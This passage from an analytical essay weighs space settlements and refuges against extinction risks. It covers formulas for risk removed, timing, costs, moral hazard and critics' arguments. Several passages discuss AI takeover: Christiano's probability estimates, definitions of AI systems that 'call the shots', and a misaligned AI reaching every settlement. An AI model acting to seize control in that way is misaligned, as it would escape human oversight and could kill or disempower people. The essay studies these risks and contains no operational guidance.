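where Δp is the risk removed over a period of T years, f(t) is the chance per year of losing the Earth's population at time t, and q(t) is the backup's conditional survival at that time. In his example of a settlement that takes 30 years to become independent, the risk is the same every year and adds up to 1 per cent over a century. With q at zero for the first 30 years and 0.9 for the other 70, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 percentage points.

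It is reasonable to assume that the risk from asteroids is spread evenly over the century, but new technology could be most dangerous soon after people invent it. The next table compares Turyshev's settlement with a refuge that takes three years to prepare and has a conditional survival of only 60 per cent. The total risk over the century is 1 per cent in both columns.

| Backup | Same risk every year | Risk halves every ten years |
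|---|---|---|
| Settlement, ready in 30 years, 90% survival | 0.63 points | 0.11 points |
| Refuge, ready in 3 years, 60% survival | 0.58 points | 0.49 points |

The settlement removes slightly more risk if the danger is constant, but the refuge removes more than four times as much as the settlement if the danger comes early.

Thirty years may also be optimistic. Turyshev declines to give a date for full independence, because nobody knows whether people can raise healthy children in low gravity. He calculates that a settlement growing by 10 per cent a year takes 23 years to grow tenfold. At that rate, a settlement of 1,000 people would take 69 years to reach Musk's million.

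Some warnings about AI concern a much shorter period. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

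A week earlier, Christiano had told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He put the chance at nearly 50 per cent if AI companies do not act, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

If the risk of an AI takeover stayed at 10 per cent a year for five years, the total chance of one would be 41 per cent. No settlement could be independent by then, even on Musk's timetable of under ten years for a city on the Moon. A refuge submarine might be ready in time, but it would still be unlikely to survive a hostile superintelligence.

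Christiano's estimates are one person's judgement, and they are not estimates of extinction. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and people can't stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but some could survive.

The 2026 expert panel expected the danger to build up more slowly. In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. On those figures, a settlement that became independent in 2050 would come too late for half of the risk up to 2100. The superforecasters of 2022 placed more than 90 per cent of their AI extinction risk after 2050, so on their figures it would come too late for less than 10 per cent of the risk.

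AI could also shorten construction if robots did most of the work. But systems able to build a settlement in a few years would need to be highly capable, and people would have to trust them before the settlement could protect anyone. The settlement would come too late if those systems turned out to be hostile, and if they turned out to be safe, much of the danger from AI would have passed by the time it was finished.

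### Settlement against prevention

A settlement can remove risk and still be a poor choice if the same money could remove more. Turyshev prefers a settlement to some alternative on Earth only if

V·p·(q − e) + (B_s − B_a) > C_s − C_a

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, q is the settlement's conditional survival, and e is the share of the risk that the alternative removes, by preventing the catastrophe or by helping people on Earth survive it. V is the value society places on avoiding extinction. C_s and C_a are the costs of the settlement and the alternative, and B_s and B_a are their other benefits, such as scientific discoveries.

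In Turyshev's example, the settlement and the alternative have equal other benefits, and the settlement's extra cost is a thousandth of V. If that extra cost is $100 billion, V is $100 trillion, roughly annual world output. When the alternative removes half of the risk, a settlement with 90 per cent conditional survival is worth the extra money only if the probability of the catastrophe exceeds 0.25 per cent. With 60 per cent conditional survival, the threshold rises to 1 per cent.

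These thresholds assume that the settlement is ready immediately. If it takes 30 years and the risk is constant over a century, its effectiveness falls from 90 to 63 per cent and the threshold rises to about 0.77 per cent. In the 60 per cent case, effectiveness falls to 42 per cent. This is below the alternative's 50 per cent, so the costlier settlement is the worse choice however likely the catastrophe is.

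People who give great weight to future generations could object that V should be far more than a year's output. Raising V tenfold lowers the threshold from 0.25 per cent to 0.025 per cent. But it doesn't strengthen the case for a settlement over an alternative that removes more risk, because it raises the value of both.

A settlement compares least favourably when the danger is AI. With a 5 per cent chance of surviving a takeover that killed everyone else, even a finished settlement would do no more to prevent extinction than AI safety work that stopped one such takeover in 20. Nobody knows what that work would cost, but one in 20 is a low target. Stopping a takeover would also save the eight billion people outside the settlement, a benefit that should be counted in B_a.

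Engineered pandemics are a better case for refuges, but prevention looks promising there too. In a survey of biosecurity experts, the median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match expert teams at solving laboratory problems with viruses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that two measures together would bring the risk back close to its original level. One is to keep the most capable models' weights private and protect those models against misuse, and the other is to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These estimates concern epidemics far smaller than one that would cause extinction. A determined state could also evade both measures, and a refuge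 would still help if they failed.

Space technology is already useful against asteroids without a settlement. NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid in 2022 and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 33 minutes. Turyshev cautions that deflecting a dangerous asteroid would depend on finding it early enough and on what it is made of.

### Dangers that settlement could create

Turyshev would subtract any new danger a settlement creates from the risk it removes. The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks those dangers are severe. In *Dark Skies* (Deudney, 2020), he argues that using space as a route for long-range missiles has already made nuclear war more likely, and that colonies would create further threats.

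The Space Review lists war between worlds and deliberate asteroid attack among the six threats Daniel Deudney describes. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* adds "restraint reversal", the loss of limits societies have placed on dangerous activities, and "hierarchy enablement", the growth of oppressive government. The Space Review's article, by a supporter of settlement, argues in response that settlements near the Earth could reduce some dangers and turn some threats of extinction into lesser catastrophes.

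Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it, and far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it. This worry is older than Deudney's book. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* traces it to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, and credits Carl Sagan with making it widely known in the 1990s.

Natural impacts that could cause extinction are so rare that even a small chance of someone misusing asteroid-moving technology could outweigh the risk from them. A traditional estimate puts the chance of such an impact at one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. If the technology created even a 1 in 100,000 chance per century of a deliberate impact that large, it would add ten times as much risk as the natural impacts it could prevent. Such an attack would be slow, though, and others with the same technology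 might notice it and deflect the asteroid.

The philosopher Émile Torres argues more broadly in Nautilus that as people spread through space, evolution and technology would turn them into different species with different cultures, who would find it hard to understand or trust one another. Each group would arm itself in case of attack, and its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat and arm themselves too. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

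Torres argues that no government could keep the peace across interstellar distances by punishing violence, as governments can on Earth, because a call for help would take years to arrive. Threatening retaliation would also work badly, since a victim with thousands of possible enemies might not know whom to strike. In an academic article quoted by Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres concludes that people should delay settling space, and "the longer the delay, the better".

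In his reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2018) objects that Torres treats the solar system and the galaxy alike. Signals within the solar system take minutes or hours, so distance would not stop people on Earth and Mars from talking to each other or sharing institutions. He says there is no support for the idea that a Mars colony would lead to new species and deadly conflict.

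He also argues that interstellar war would make little sense. Defenders would have an enormous advantage in supplies and information, and could destroy whatever attackers came to seize. Billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources without a fight. A weapon that destroyed the Milky Way by scattering its stars would need more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release.

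Ćirković's reply is convincing about the distant future but less so about Mars. If Mars is close enough to share a government with Earth, it is also close enough to attack, because a missile would take months to arrive rather than thousands of years. Neither side could retreat to an undefended star. Ćirković also expects future beings to lose the aggression that humans evolved, but this is as speculative as the wars Torres fears.

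His strongest objection is that different cultures and even species could develop on Earth without any space settlement, and would live much closer together. Preventing this divergence would take a repressive government. The objection shows that staying on Earth has dangers too, but it doesn't settle whether a Mars colony would add to them.

A settlement could reduce the risk of extinction and still make people on Earth less safe. Suppose Turyshev's settlement removes 0.63 percentage points of extinction risk but also creates a 0.5-point chance of a war that kills everyone on Earth, and the settlers have an even chance of surviving it. The war adds 0.25 points of extinction risk, so the settlement still removes 0.38 points overall. But the chance that everyone on Earth dies rises from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. People on Earth would have good reason to object, even though someone who counted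 only extinction would approve of the settlement.

### Lifeboats for the rich

A backup could also lead people to take more risks, an effect of insurance that economists call moral hazard. This is a particular concern because some potential funders of settlements also run companies that develop dangerous technology. Boston Review's *Dark Skies*, a review of Deudney's book, names Musk, Jeff Bezos and Richard Branson as ultra-rich supporters of space settlement. Musk is developing both AI and rockets that might help people escape the harm it causes.

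How careless people would have to become to cancel a backup's benefit depends on the danger. If the backup had a 60 per cent chance of surviving a pandemic that killed everyone else, people would have to make such a pandemic two and a half times as likely to bring the risk of extinction back to its original level. If it had a 5 per cent chance of surviving an AI catastrophe that killed everyone else, making that catastrophe about 5 per cent more likely would be enough. Any increase in the danger would leave everyone without a place in the backup worse off.

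Nobody has measured whether refuges make their owners take more risks. Billionaires have a lot to lose on Earth, and Mars would be a miserable place to spend the rest of their lives, so a distant colony probably gives them little false comfort, though a luxurious bunker might give them more. Choosing residents by lottery, as Jebari proposes, would largely remove the problem because the people making dangerous decisions would have almost no chance of getting a place, whereas they could buy one in a settlement that sells tickets.

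### Is a 30 per cent chance good enough?

The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, defends settling Mars even if the attempt will probably fail. He responds to Ian Stoner, who argues that colonising Mars would be wrong because it would damage an object of great scientific interest. Stoner also thinks a colony would protect against few dangers and that other precautions would do better, since even the dinosaurs, in his view, died out for lack of a way to keep warm rather than a space programme.

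Gottlieb asks the reader to imagine a newly discovered pyramid that contains the best hope of a cure for cancer. Trying to get the cure would destroy the pyramid and cost billions of dollars, with only a 30 per cent chance of success. He expects most people to consider the attempt worthwhile. Saving humanity matters even more than curing cancer, so he concludes that settling Mars is permissible at similar odds, which he considers a conservative estimate.

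He adds that a colony's distance protects against more kinds of danger than asteroid detection does, and that Mars could be a step towards a better second home. He also argues for starting early, since nobody buys health insurance "only when death is at your door". This is a good argument against waiting for a warning, because a settlement takes decades to build.

The example assumes that the pyramid contains the best available chance of a cure, but a supporter of Mars has to prove the equivalent claim about a settlement. If Turyshev's settlement had only a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, its benefit would fall from 0.63 points to 0.19. An alternative available today could match that by removing about a fifth of the risk.

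Gottlieb thinks he has shown that settling Mars is permissible, but not that it is a duty. He says that showing it is a duty would require a full comparison with other measures, such as reducing nuclear stockpiles, and a defense of the claim that we have an obligation to make humanity last.

### Would more planets end the dangerous period?

Supporters often value settlement because they see the present as an unusually dangerous period that will end once people live on many worlds. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much this argument depends on the danger ending. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to last (1 − r)/r more centuries. At Ord's estimate of one in six, that is only five centuries.

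Suppose a backup removes 3.7 percentage points of that risk, the total from Ord's column, but lasts for only one century. It adds about 22 years to humanity's expected future. If people maintain it in every later century, the expected future rises from 5 centuries to 6.7. But if the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after the present one, removing the same 3.7 points this century adds about 370 centuries. The prospect of an enormous future therefore justifies a backup only if the risk falls sharply afterwards, which the backup alone would not achieve.

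Ćirković argues that a single biosphere is always more fragile than several. If there were many independent settlements, only one would have to survive each disaster to repopulate the others. That protects well against asteroids, local wars and most germs. But if some danger has a 1 per cent chance per century of destroying every settlement at once, humanity can't expect to last more than about 100 centuries, however many settlements it has.

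Ord doubts that settling other planets would be enough, because war, disease and tyranny could spread between them and a misaligned AI would probably reach them all. With enough settlements, a few might cut themselves off, but a hostile AI could still send ships anywhere in the solar system. Even with 2006 technology, NASA's New Horizons probe reached Pluto in less than ten years.

AI accounts for more than half of the existential risk in Ord's estimate. Learning to control it would remove most of the danger he describes without anyone leaving Earth, while settlements on other planets would probably be little help against AI that people couldn't control. Settlements could help most if people had already made AI safe but still faced a threat from engineered germs.
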